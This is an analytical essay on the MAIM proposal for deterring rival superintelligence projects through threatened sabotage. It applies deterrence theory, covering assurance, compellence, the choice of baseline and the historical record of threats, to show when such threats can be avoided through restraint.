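# Whether a threat the target can avoid through restraint counts as deterrence: the case of threats against rival AI projects

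## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Deterrence means discouraging an act not yet taken by making its expected result worse than that of holding back. Military planners have used the idea since the early Cold War, mostly against invasion and nuclear attack. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that states can also deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, by threatening to sabotage projects that attempt it. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

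"Superintelligence Strategy" describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a "deterrence regime" in which a state's bid for sole dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". Deterrence succeeds when the rival holds back and the threatener leaves it alone, whereas preventive sabotage is an attack. Critics have therefore read MAIM as a doctrine of first strikes, and its defenders have answered that it is self-defence. Whether one policy can be both a deterrent and a preventive attack depends largely on whether a state can keep its AI projects intact through restraint, a question that can be discussed in terms much older than AI.

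### Threats and attacks

A shopkeeper who puts up a sign saying he prosecutes thieves is practicing deterrence in its simplest form, since he wants his customers only to continue not stealing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives Taiwan as a military example. The United States tries to dissuade China from a large-scale attack on the island by raising the prospect of military intervention and severe economic harm, while staying deliberately vague about exactly what it would do. The trigger, which many writers call a red line, is the act that would bring the response, in this case the attack. China shows restraint by not launching such an attack.

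The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" for the use of a threat to make someone stop, undo or hand over something. A landlord who tells a tenant to get rid of the dog or lose the flat is using compellence. The United Nations Security Council did the same in November 1990, when it authorised member states to use force unless Iraq left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. Unlike the customer in the shop, Iraq could not comply by doing nothing.

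Threats also differ in how they discourage an adversary. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes convincing an adversary that it will fail from convincing it that even success will leave it worse off. Strategists call the first denial and the second punishment. A good bicycle lock deters theft by denial, and a heavy fine deters it by punishment. Among states, MIRI's example of denial is arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion, and its example of punishment is imposing economic sanctions on the invader.

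The remaining two terms describe attacks. A preemptive attack forestalls an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack aims to stop a danger that may arise later. Knocking a bottle out of a man's hand as he draws it back to swing is preemptive, whereas sneaking into a quarrelsome neighbour's shed to break his hunting rifle, in case the quarrel one day turns violent, is preventive. Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massed in Sinai, is the textbook case of preemption, though historians still argue about how close an Egyptian assault was. As Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States seriously considered a preventive attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb.

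A preventive war, in the standard sense, is one a state starts because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, defines preventive attack more loosely in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). His definition covers armed force and "associated means" such as cyberattacks when a state uses them to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. It clearly covers sabotage of a rival's AI laboratory.

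A threat of preventive attack can therefore be a deterrent, since "deterrent" describes the threat and "preventive" describes the attack. A state can make such a threat in the hope of never carrying it out. The practical problem is that a government can call any plan of attack a deterrent by attaching a condition to it. The label is meaningful only if the condition affects whether the government attacks.

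### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built a superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival in two ways. If it kept control of the system, it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, enough power to upend the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. If it lost control, it would endanger everyone, including itself. They conclude that no great power would wait for either outcome without acting. Their main example of what would trigger action is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors.

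The responses they envisage escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. They think the milder responses are fairly easy to use and hard to defend against, so physical strikes are probably unnecessary. A state that seeks an AI monopoly, they write, "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". A state that assumes this may never start. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says that the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter destabilising projects.

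They expect the standoff to need maintenance. They want rivals to explain the escalation ladder to one another so that nobody mistakes a low rung for a high one, and to build large data centres away from cities. They also want inspections, so that a state can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. They present the standoff as temporary, a way to gain time for better verification.

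The name was chosen to echo mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the Cold War. Each had enough well-protected nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. The threat in MAD is to retaliate after an attack.

In MAIM it comes first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, say so openly. They call MAIM a form of preemption, compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and point out that it does not depend on retaliation at all. (Their word is "preemption" where the original paper has "preventive"; on the definitions above the difference is whether the danger is imminent, and they hold that a rival on course to sole possession of superintelligence is an imminent danger.)

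This reversal gives sabotage a value that nuclear retaliation mostly lacks, a difference that the parallel with MAD tends to hide. A country whose cities lie in ruins gains little by destroying its enemy's, so a nuclear threat is useful almost entirely because the enemy believes it beforehand. Sabotaging an AI project removes or delays what the saboteur fears, so a frightened state might want to do it whether or not it had ever issued a warning, and might be tempted to do it early. This makes the threat more believable, but it also makes it harder to know whether a restrained rival is really safe.

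It also puts most of MAIM on the side of denial, since the lower rungs work by making the project fail. MIRI holds that the threat becomes punishment when the attacks spread to non-AI assets, and doubts that it can stay below that point. MIRI thinks sabotage would probably delay a determined state without stopping it, and that delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is world dominance. The threatener would then have to rely on the upper rungs, where the risk of war is greatest.

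MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and critics sometimes respond to one when the other was meant. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It restates the forecast as three links: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%); China therefore attacks American AI development (60%); and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Each probability is one researcher's judgement and is conditional on the earlier links, so the whole chain has a probability of roughly 25%. That figure is closer to the chance that sabotage slows the race than to the chance that deterrence does, because the second link, as Delaney words it, holds only if attacks set American AI back by at least six months. If the threat worked so well that China never attacked,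 the second link would fail.

### The two positions

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is directed at those who bid for dominance, and that bidding for dominance is the aggressive act. Critics at RAND had called the threat of sabotage coercive, which they say "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They see the pursuit of total power over everyone else as the unilateral and coercive act, and a rival's threat to disrupt it as an attempt to preserve some balance. They would tie the threat to especially risky paths of development, above all the intelligence recursion, so that states have a reason to choose less risky ones. They accept that attacks launched too early or on poor intelligence would make conflict more likely, but they attribute that danger to the race for superintelligence itself, since states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a doctrine. They argue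 that escalation ladders, inspections and continuing talks about where the lines lie would make this "unstructured preemption" more stable.

The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr set out their objections in a March 2025 commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later extended the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD: the nuclear powers stayed at peace because neither could strike first and get away with it, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no obvious threshold at which an attack would be justified, and he doubts that any intelligence service could follow a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war. In his view, a standing threat to attack would therefore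 be a threat to start a war "over ambiguous conditions", with each side watching the other in a state close to paranoia. He wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI progress, and to focus on being able to withstand an attack.

Both sides expect a dangerous period of suspicion. They disagree about whether announcing the threat of sabotage makes that period safer, which depends on how a rival would respond.

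### Why the classification matters

Whether a threat deters depends partly on how likely the target is to be attacked if it holds back, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that going ahead with a dangerous project is worth 60 to a state, leaving aside the risk of attack, and that being attacked is worth −100. If the state goes ahead, the chance of attack is 80%, so its expected value is 60 − 80 = −20. If it holds back, the chance of attack falls to 5%, and its expected value is −5. Holding back is the better choice, so the threat has deterred. Now suppose the threat is just as harsh, but rivals are suspicious or have bad intelligence, so the chance that they attack a state that has held back is 50% instead of 5%. Holding back is then worth −50, and the state does better to go ahead at −20.

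The deterrent effect comes from the gap between the two chances of attack, which is 75 percentage points in the first case and 30 in the second. A threatener can widen the gap by making an attack more certain for those who cross the line, or by making safety more certain for those who do not. Strategists call the second method assurance. Governments that want to look tough usually focus on the first method.

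Where the gap is too small, a state has better options than restraint. It can hide its AI project. Delaney remarks that if the United States thought China very likely to attack and itself very likely to give way, its best course might be not to "(visibly)" race, which could mean either not racing or racing in secret. A state can also speed up, because a side that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to prevent the attack, as Mazarr and his colleagues observe. Or it can make its project harder to destroy. Mueller lists concealment, deception, tougher facilities and spare capacity among the ways to make a preventive attack look unlikely to succeed, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, base a strategy on making a country's AI sector resilient enough to deter attack.

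The two camps give opposite advice about fortifying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against it, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, because MAIM depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival which hardens its projects and dismisses demands for transparency under mounting pressure has amply confirmed its belligerent intentions. That inference is sound if restraint would have kept the rival safe. If it would not have, a government with no aggressive aims would have the same reason to harden its projects and refuse inspections, and its neighbours would take these precautions as proof of a bid for dominance.

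## What makes a threat avoidable

A government considering restraint wants some reason to think that restraint will protect it. Most deterrent threats give that reason implicitly. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling describes a gunman who warns someone walking towards him, "One more step and I shoot". Schelling writes that this can deter only if it comes with an implicit assurance: "And if you stop I won't" (p. 74). Without that assurance, the walker would expect to be shot either way and would gain nothing by stopping.

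Schelling allows for one exception. A walker who stops while still out of range is safe whatever the gunman intends. Few AI projects have that protection, because hackers and missiles can reach a data centre whatever its owner trains in it. A state that holds back therefore has to rely on the threatener choosing not to attack.

The assurance becomes easier to believe over time. As long as the walker keeps his distance and the gunman does not fire, the gunman is visibly keeping his promise. A gunman who orders the walker back a mile has a harder task, because he must also persuade the walker that he won't order him back a second mile. Schelling thinks little except a long record of keeping one's word could show this in advance.

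### The condition in symbols

A general condition follows from the earlier example, in which the gap between two chances of attack decided whether the threat deterred. Let B be what the target gains by crossing the trigger, compared with holding back, and let C be the cost to the target of an attack. Let p be the chance that the threatener attacks after the target has crossed, and q the chance that it attacks even though the target has held back. On average, crossing is worth B − pC to the target and holding back is worth −qC. The target does better to hold back only if −qC is greater than B − pC, which rearranges to:

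(p − q) × C > B

Suppose B = 30, C = 100 and p = 0.6, all invented for illustration. If q is 0.1, (p − q)C is 50, which exceeds the gain of 30, so the threat deters. If q rises to 0.4, (p − q)C falls to 20 and the target crosses. The target is nonetheless in more danger than before, because the risk from crossing (p) is unchanged and the risk from holding back (q) has quadrupled.

A threatener in this position could deter by making the punishment harsher, raising C above 150 while q stays at 0.4, or by leaving C at 100 and bringing q below 0.3. If q equals p, no punishment deters, however harsh. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), a political scientist's study of why threats fail, illustrates this with the fool in *King Lear*, who complains that one person would whip him for telling the truth and another for lying, and that he is sometimes whipped for keeping quiet, and who goes on saying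 what he likes.

Economists who study crime reached the same result for courts. In their standard theory, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) recount, convicting an innocent person undermines deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does. *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando 2004) examines the traditional reasoning, which is that wrongful convictions reduce the benefit of staying innocent. That reasoning assumes that the extra risk falls mainly on the innocent. If a burglar is as likely as his honest neighbour to go to prison for somebody else's burglary, the risk makes both choices worse by about the same amount and roughly cancels out. Similarly, a small chance of war with a rival over an unrelated matter gives a state no reason to cross an AI trigger, because it adds about equally to p and q. This no longer holds when the unrelated danger is large, because a state that expects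 war anyway has less to lose by provoking one.

The condition also assumes that the target keeps its gain even if the threatener attacks, as a thief might keep the loot after paying a fine. Successful sabotage removes the gain, so the target gets B only if no attack comes, and the condition becomes (p − q) × C > (1 − p) × B. With the same numbers and q at 0.4, the left side is 20 and the right side is 12, so the threat now deters. A threat of reliable denial can therefore still deter when rivals are too suspicious of each other for a threat of punishment to work.

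Sabotage of AI would probably not be so reliable. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI's author warns that the sample is limited, but this outcome is roughly what one would expect if players thought they would be sabotaged whether or not they raced.

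MIRI also lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The red line must cover every route to the unwanted act, and the threatener must be able to monitor it and communicate it. The threatener must also be able and willing to respond, the response must outweigh the prize, and the target must be responsive to incentives. None of the seven requires that a state be safe if it stays behind the line, though good monitoring would help with that. MIRI mentions assurances only at the end, as a subject for further research. American governments have also emphasized threats over assurances. In the National Security Strategies they have published since 1987, Pauly counts on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

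### Four requirements

A low q does not help a target that does not know what to avoid or cannot do without it. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, writes that the victim of a threat has to know what the threatener wants and may also need assurance about what the threatener does not want. A threat is avoidable to the extent that the target can tell what is forbidden, can do without it, can show that it has complied, and has reason to believe that the threatener will not punish it if it complies. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

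A target that is unsure what will trigger a threat can often still avoid it by keeping well clear, but it then has to give up more than it would if it knew where the trigger lay. Villagers living beside an unmarked minefield, for example, could easily walk round it if they knew where it began. They would not have to prove that they had kept out, and no mine would explode under them if they had. Because they can't tell where the minefield begins, they have to stay out of the whole valley, which they can do only if they have other land to farm.

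Suppose a landowner, in a drought, threatens to shoot anyone who draws water from the only well. Everybody understands the rule, he can see who obeys it, and he keeps his word. His neighbours will still go to the well, because they cannot live without water. In the algebra, B is very large, because it measures how much better crossing is than holding back, and holding back here means dying of thirst. Pauly treats demands for regime change in much the same way, writing that "targets do not commit suicide for fear of death."

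A boss threatens to sack anyone who talks to the press. An employee may know exactly what counts as talking, lose nothing by staying silent, and trust the boss never to knowingly punish a loyal worker. But if anonymous stories keep appearing, he still cannot prove that they did not come from him, and he may lose his job even though he stayed silent.

When hackers locked the city of Baltimore's computers in May 2019, they made a clear demand for $76,000, which the city could afford. The mayor refused to pay, partly because he had no guarantee that they would unlock the files. A similar lack of assurance may explain why the United States failed to deter China from entering the Korean War. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, summarises the political scientist Thomas Christensen's argument that Mao did not believe America's implied promises of restraint.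 When American forces crossed the 38th parallel on 7 October 1950, Mao concluded that they would end up fighting China whatever he did. Korea is a less clear example than Baltimore, because an American army near the Chinese border may also have made staying out too dangerous.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 comes close to meeting all four requirements, although the American threat was compellent, since the Soviet missiles were already on the island. Schelling observes that the United States plainly wanted the missiles gone, that the Soviet Union could plainly remove them, and that both sides had a fair idea of how quickly this could happen and how the United States might check it. President Kennedy supplied the assurance by pledging not to invade Cuba. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly ranks this pledge above the better-known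 secret offer to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He acknowledges that this is a minority view, but cites evidence from Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October, which did not mention the trade.

For AI projects, these requirements conflict. The surest way for a state to show that it has held back is to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, but doing so would also show a possible saboteur where to strike. The state would therefore want firmer assurances before admitting inspectors, while its rival would want to inspect before giving any.

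### Whether deterrence requires an avoidable threat

A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat that his victim can avoid. The victim knows what to do, can usually afford to lose the wallet, hands it over where the robber can see, and has some reason to think the robber would rather leave than commit murder. This is still compellence, because the robber wants the victim to do something. So a threat against an AI project's data centres is not deterrence just because the state could save them by shutting the project down.

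Even a perfectly avoidable threat can fail. If p is 0.6 and C is 100, the expected loss from crossing is 60, so a target with 70 to gain will still cross, even though it would face no danger if it held back.

It is harder to say whether deterrence requires a threat to be avoidable. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Israel had not threatened the project beforehand, so Syria had no chance to save it by complying. Pauly therefore classes the strike as covert brute force and leaves it out of his list of attempts at coercion. Yet the strike may have led other governments to decide against building reactors of their own. If so, it deterred them, and because they had not started building, they could avoid the threat they inferred from it by not starting. Anyone who says that an attack "restores deterrence" therefore has to say whom it deters,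 because other states may be able to avoid a similar attack even if the state that was hit had no chance to avoid this one.

The two audiences can even give a threatener conflicting incentives. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release. On Pauly's account, he wanted to warn other would-be hostage-takers. They could have learned from the strikes that seizing Americans is dangerous, as Kissinger intended, which raises p. But they could also have learned that returning the hostages does not stop the bombing, which raises q.

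Avoidability comes in degrees. In the example with q at 0.1, the threatener attacks one in ten of the targets that hold back, through faulty intelligence or anger, and the threat still deters. Restraint removes five-sixths of the target's risk of attack in that case, but only a third when q is 0.4. This fraction, (p − q) ÷ p, is a reasonable measure of how avoidable a threat is. It does not by itself determine whether the threat works, since even with q at 0.4 a target with only 10 to gain would hold back. A government with modest ambitions in AI might give way to a threat it considered erratic and unjust. But a threat must be at least partly avoidable to deter, because a target with anything to gain will cross once q is as high as p.

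A policy defended as deterrence could therefore succeed on average while the threatener still carried out a fair number of preventive attacks on states that had complied. To detect this problem, one would have to count both how many states held back and how many of those the threatener attacked.

### The nuclear benchmark

For much of the Cold War, the nuclear superpowers needed little effort to make the assurance credible. If an American president had attacked the Soviet Union despite its restraint, he would have brought about the destruction of his own cities. Soviet leaders knew that he understood this, so they did not need to trust his good will. Cebul and colleagues remark that even an unspoken assurance seemed highly credible in those circumstances. The threat was harder to believe, because it required the United States to risk New York to avenge an attack on an ally. Pauly thinks this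 is partly why scholars learned so much about making threats believable and so little about assurances.

Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He is comparing it with the secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive an attack and hit back. He concedes that both superpowers experimented with weapons and doctrines for fighting and winning a nuclear war, but he believes their senior leaders always recognised that large-scale nuclear strikes would be futile.

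Nuclear weapons made the assurance believable only where enough of them could survive a first strike. If bombers sit on open airfields, whichever side attacks first may destroy the other's ability to retaliate, and two governments that both want peace can frighten each other into war. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of his earlier work, describes two gunslingers, each of whom will probably die if she shoots second. Each has to fire as soon as she thinks the other is about to fire, or thinks the other expects her to. In the terms used above, q is no longer a fixed number, because each side's fear of attack raises the other's. Schelling points out that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner.

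A state that would gain from attacking a restrained rival is in a different position from a Cold War president. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the state values setting back the rival's AI programme at 20, because the rival might cross the trigger some day, and counts the risk of being discovered in covert sabotage as a loss of 5. Sabotage then brings a net gain of 15, although the rival has done nothing wrong. Declaring that it will leave restrained rivals alone does not change that gain. The declaration is believable only if the state would lose at least another 15 by breaking it, perhaps through reprisals or the anger of its allies.

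Because MAIM is mutual, the rival can sabotage in return, which could give a state some reason not to attack. This works only if the rival can tell who attacked it, which covert sabotage is designed to prevent, and still has the means to retaliate. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so the assurance lacks the support it had in the Cold War. Mazarr would try to restore that support by having each country keep the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so that no attacker could expect a strike on its AI sector to go unpunished.

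### Research on assurance

Steps that make a threat more believable often make the assurance that the target will be spared if it complies less believable. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (*International Security*, 2024), Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. An army massing on a border shows resolve, but it looks the same as an army about to invade. Pauly thinks the dilemma helps explain why American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on who is counting, although no country has had more power to carry them out.

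His book gives several reasons why a target might suffer after complying. The coercer may be insincere, as Japan was in 1941, when it kept negotiating with the United States after deciding on war. It may have attached several demands to one punishment. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, South Africa's leaders believed that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions while apartheid continued. A coercer may also lose control of its partners. In 1757 a French general granted terms to the British garrison of Fort William Henry, in colonial New York, but France's Native allies attacked the retreating columns because the terms denied them plunder. Finally, a target that admits what it has done may reveal secrets that make the coercer angrier or more ambitious. The United States and China are in dispute over Taiwan and trade as well as AI, so either might wonder whether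 restraint in one field would spare it punishment over another.

Pauly tests these ideas on the governments of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, which all came under pressure over their nuclear programmes. He draws on archives, interviews and captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. For the moments when leaders debated how to respond, he rates the credibility they saw in the threats and in the assurances as low, medium or high, and he compares each government with itself at other times. He finds that concessions followed increases in the credibility of assurances more closely than increases in the credibility of threats. By the later 1990s Saddam had concluded that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he stopped cooperating.

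This method is better at explaining why particular leaders gave way than at showing how often assurance decides the outcome, and the ratings rest on one scholar's reading of the documents. Pauly also reports a case that fits his theory less well. In 2003 Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons programme under a severe military threat, though nobody had tried to reassure it. He replies that the concession was only partial, that the work moved underground and into more deniable forms, and that Iran's leaders then tentatively sought an assurance. In his broader count, 15 of 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes by threats won some concession, but he includes even temporary concessions and does not offer the success rate as evidence for his theory.

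Pauly allows for imperfect assurances. He describes compliance as a gamble, in which a target accepts a greater risk of betrayal when the threatened punishment is more severe. Likewise, in the algebra, a larger C can make up for a smaller gap between p and q. His cases all concern compellence, where he expects assurance to be hardest, but he also applies the idea to deterrence in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*. It argues that reassurance complements deterrence there, and that pressing North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons can undermine it.

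The survey experiment that Cebul and colleagues ran in March 2018 separates the credibility of threats from the credibility of assurances more clearly. They gave a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans a story about a future confrontation with China, varying how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint after an earlier dispute. Respondents who read about a stronger China found its threats more believable and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Respondents were most willing to accept China's demands when they believed both. A government in a crisis may react differently from members of the public answering a questionnaire, and the researchers accept that the size of the effects might differ among leaders.

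Their result suggests that a threatener can lose its deterrent by getting stronger. Suppose new sabotage tools raise p from 0.6 to 0.8 but also make the rival more suspicious of their owner, which raises the rival's estimate of q from 0.1 to 0.4. With C still at 100, the left side of the condition drops from 50 to 40, so a rival with 45 to gain that used to hold back now goes ahead.

In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus (2017) give assurance a narrower role. They formally model a state that can threaten to fight if challenged and promise not to attack if left unchallenged. They find threats widely useful because each side usually prefers a range of settlements to war, and a threat helps a state get a better settlement within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would otherwise follow, either because power is shifting or because the sides place too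 little value on the outcomes between victory and defeat. In the model, a public assurance is believable because a leader who breaks it is penalized at home. Cebul and colleagues doubt that such domestic penalties do much to convince foreigners.

Kydd and McManus seem to contradict Pauly, who thinks successful coercion always needs some assurance, but much of the difference is over what counts as an assurance. Kydd and McManus ask when a state needs to give an explicit promise, while Pauly includes the assurance that any conditional threat implies. The two conditions in Kydd and McManus's model also apply to AI. If the AI race is as fast and winner-takes-all as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, then under the model states would need to give explicit assurances alongside their threats. If AI instead advances gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, there is more room for settlements both sides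 can accept and somewhat less need for promises.

Promises can also be lies. Kydd and McManus discuss false assurances in connection with the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when Hitler declared that this border region of Czechoslovakia was his last territorial demand in Europe. Czechoslovakia gave up the region and the border fortifications in it. Six months later German troops occupied Prague without a battle.

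## Not starting and stopping: when a demand for restraint is compellence

Czechoslovakia had to hand over land it already held, so anyone would call Hitler's demand compellent. Demands about AI are harder to classify because the projects are already running. Suppose a man's neighbour has practised the trumpet every evening for a year, and the man threatens to call the police if he hears it tonight. The man may think he is only protecting the peace and quiet that everyone is entitled to, but the neighbour will think he has to give up something he has always done.

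They disagree about the baseline, the state of affairs that counts as normal. Schelling noticed the difficulty. He writes that a threat meant to deter a target from continuing what it is already doing "has some of the character of a compellent threat", because the target has to change its behaviour and the threatener may have to start hurting it instead of waiting.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a state doubles the size of its largest training run every year, and a rival threatens to sabotage any run larger than this year's. The threat is deterrent if the baseline is what the state is doing now, since the state can comply by keeping its runs at the same size. But the state already has chips on order and power stations half built for larger runs. Compared with those plans, complying means giving up next year's growth, and its government may well see that as a retreat.

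The two sides of the MAIM debate use different baselines, which partly explains why they disagree about who the aggressor is. Hendrycks and Khoja start from the balance of power, which a bid for dominance would disturb. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, start from accepted practice. They write that governments see training AI as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right about the long run, but a government that receives a threat will judge it by the norms it holds at the time.

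Political scientists have had the same dispute about older threats. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan, and Huth and Russett counted these threats as deterrent. Lebow and Stein replied that the threats looked compellent to Beijing, because they pressed China to accept the division of its own country. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, recounts the dispute and concedes that the distinction may be "in the eye of the beholder". For his own data, he counts a threat as compellent only if the target would have to change something material, a rule he says implies no judgement about who is in the right. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call the warning compellent because Washington had already approved the crossing, but Sechser leaves it out because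 American troops had not yet crossed.

This rule suits AI because an outsider can apply it without first deciding who the aggressor is. It is less useful for predicting how a target will react, since a government may find cancelling an expensive plan as painful as stopping something it is already doing.

It also makes the classification depend on timing. As Schelling describes, the American demand over Cuba was compellent only because an earlier warning against putting weapons there had failed. Similarly, a threat against fully autonomous AI research is deterrent until the research starts and compellent from then on. A state that starts quickly and in secret can therefore leave its rival with the harder task of compelling it to stop.

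### A ban, a halt and inspections

A demand that a state not begin fully autonomous AI research is deterrent as long as people still direct the work. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, but under Sechser's rule a plan to begin does not make the demand compellent, just as it did not in the Korean case.

The demand is also fairly easy to accept, because the state can carry on as before without admitting it was frightened. Schelling points out that China never had to acknowledge that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, a small island off its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. China kept saying it would take the island when it was ready. Delaney suggests that the United States could likewise attribute a slowdown to its own worries about safety.

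A demand to halt the present training programme is compellent, because the state would have to switch off computers that are running. Its rivals, companies and voters would probably notice. The United States faced a similar problem over Quemoy. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, used to say that the country had no vital interest in the island but could not leave it under duress, so Chinese pressure made the Americans more determined to stay. Schelling thinks a threatener can sometimes soften the humiliation by making its demands privately or leaving them a little vague, though vague demands are harder to follow. Wildeford and Delaney think opponents of an AI settlement with China could portray it as weakness or as giving in to blackmail, and might block it even if it was in America's interest.

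A demand to halt also has no natural limit. Schelling contrasts an order to stay put, which is simple, with an order to go back, which raises the question of how far. A government told to halt would need to know when it had to stop, for how long, and whether it could still run its existing models, train small ones and buy chips. Without a deadline, it could put off complying indefinitely. Schelling thinks compellence requires a deadline, although Sechser reports that threateners rarely state one.

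Even after the computers are off, the developers can restart from a saved copy of the model. Schelling observes that when compliance means continued good behaviour, the threatener needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the punishment. The threatener would therefore have to keep its means of sabotage ready, and the state that had halted its project would remain under threat.

A demand to admit inspectors is also compellent, and Sechser classes demands to accept weapons inspectors as demands for a change of policy. Admitting inspectors may be a smaller sacrifice for a state than halting, because it can keep its programme, but it gives the state more reason to fear further demands. Schelling imagines that once the missiles had left Cuba, the United States might have had afterthoughts about the antiaircraft batteries and wanted those removed too before it lifted the blockade. Inspectors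 make such afterthoughts more likely because they find things, and a team sent to check one building for autonomous research might end up asking about military software or the building next door.

Either demand becomes deterrent once the state has agreed to it. Once inspectors are in place, a threat to respond if the state expels them requires only that it let them stay. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they had some way to detect and stop violations. Using threats to prevent those violations is deterrence. They also hope that threats will push reluctant states to join the agreement, which is compellence and probably harder.

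### The record of compellent threats

Most strategists believe that compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser lists the usual explanations: the threatener has to make the first move, giving in invites further demands, open compliance is humiliating, and people are especially reluctant to lose what they already have. He adds that there is surprisingly little evidence for the belief, partly because the standard datasets of international crises do not separate compellent threats from deterrent ones.

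He therefore built a dataset of compellent threats. He searched those collections, earlier case studies and histories of conflict for cases in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened to use force if it refused. He left out threats against rebels and terrorists, threats between states already at war, and unstated demands, which the target might have misunderstood. He kept threats that look insincere in hindsight, because insincerity is not always obvious when a state makes a threat. One example is the American ultimatum to Iraq in 2003. Some scholars think the United States would have invaded whatever Iraq did.

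Sechser found 210 such threats between November 1918 and 2001. The target complied with the main substance of the demands in 87 of them (41.4 per cent). He does not count it as compliance if the threatener took by force what it had demanded, as the United States and its allies did in Kuwait in 1991. Threateners that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded half the time, compared with one time in eight for those that did neither.

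Stronger threateners did worse. Those that outspent their targets on their armed forces succeeded in 36 per cent of cases, against 60 per cent for the rest, and nuclear states threatening non-nuclear ones succeeded in only 6 cases out of 33. Sechser suggests that targets have more reason to stand firm against a powerful threatener because more of their reputation is at stake. These comparisons do not account for other differences between the cases. *Standoffs*, a later book chapter on more than 200 compellent threats, also finds that states with nuclear weapons compel no more successfully than states without. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent, but they expect a large nuclear advantage to help in crises that states entered without taking that advantage into account.

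Studies of deterrence report higher success rates than studies of compellence. Sechser cites Huth's figure of about 59 per cent for threats made to protect another state and Danilovic's figure of 50 per cent for such threats among great powers. The difference fits the common belief that deterrence is easier than compellence, but Sechser calls this conclusion tentative because states choose when to make threats and against whom.

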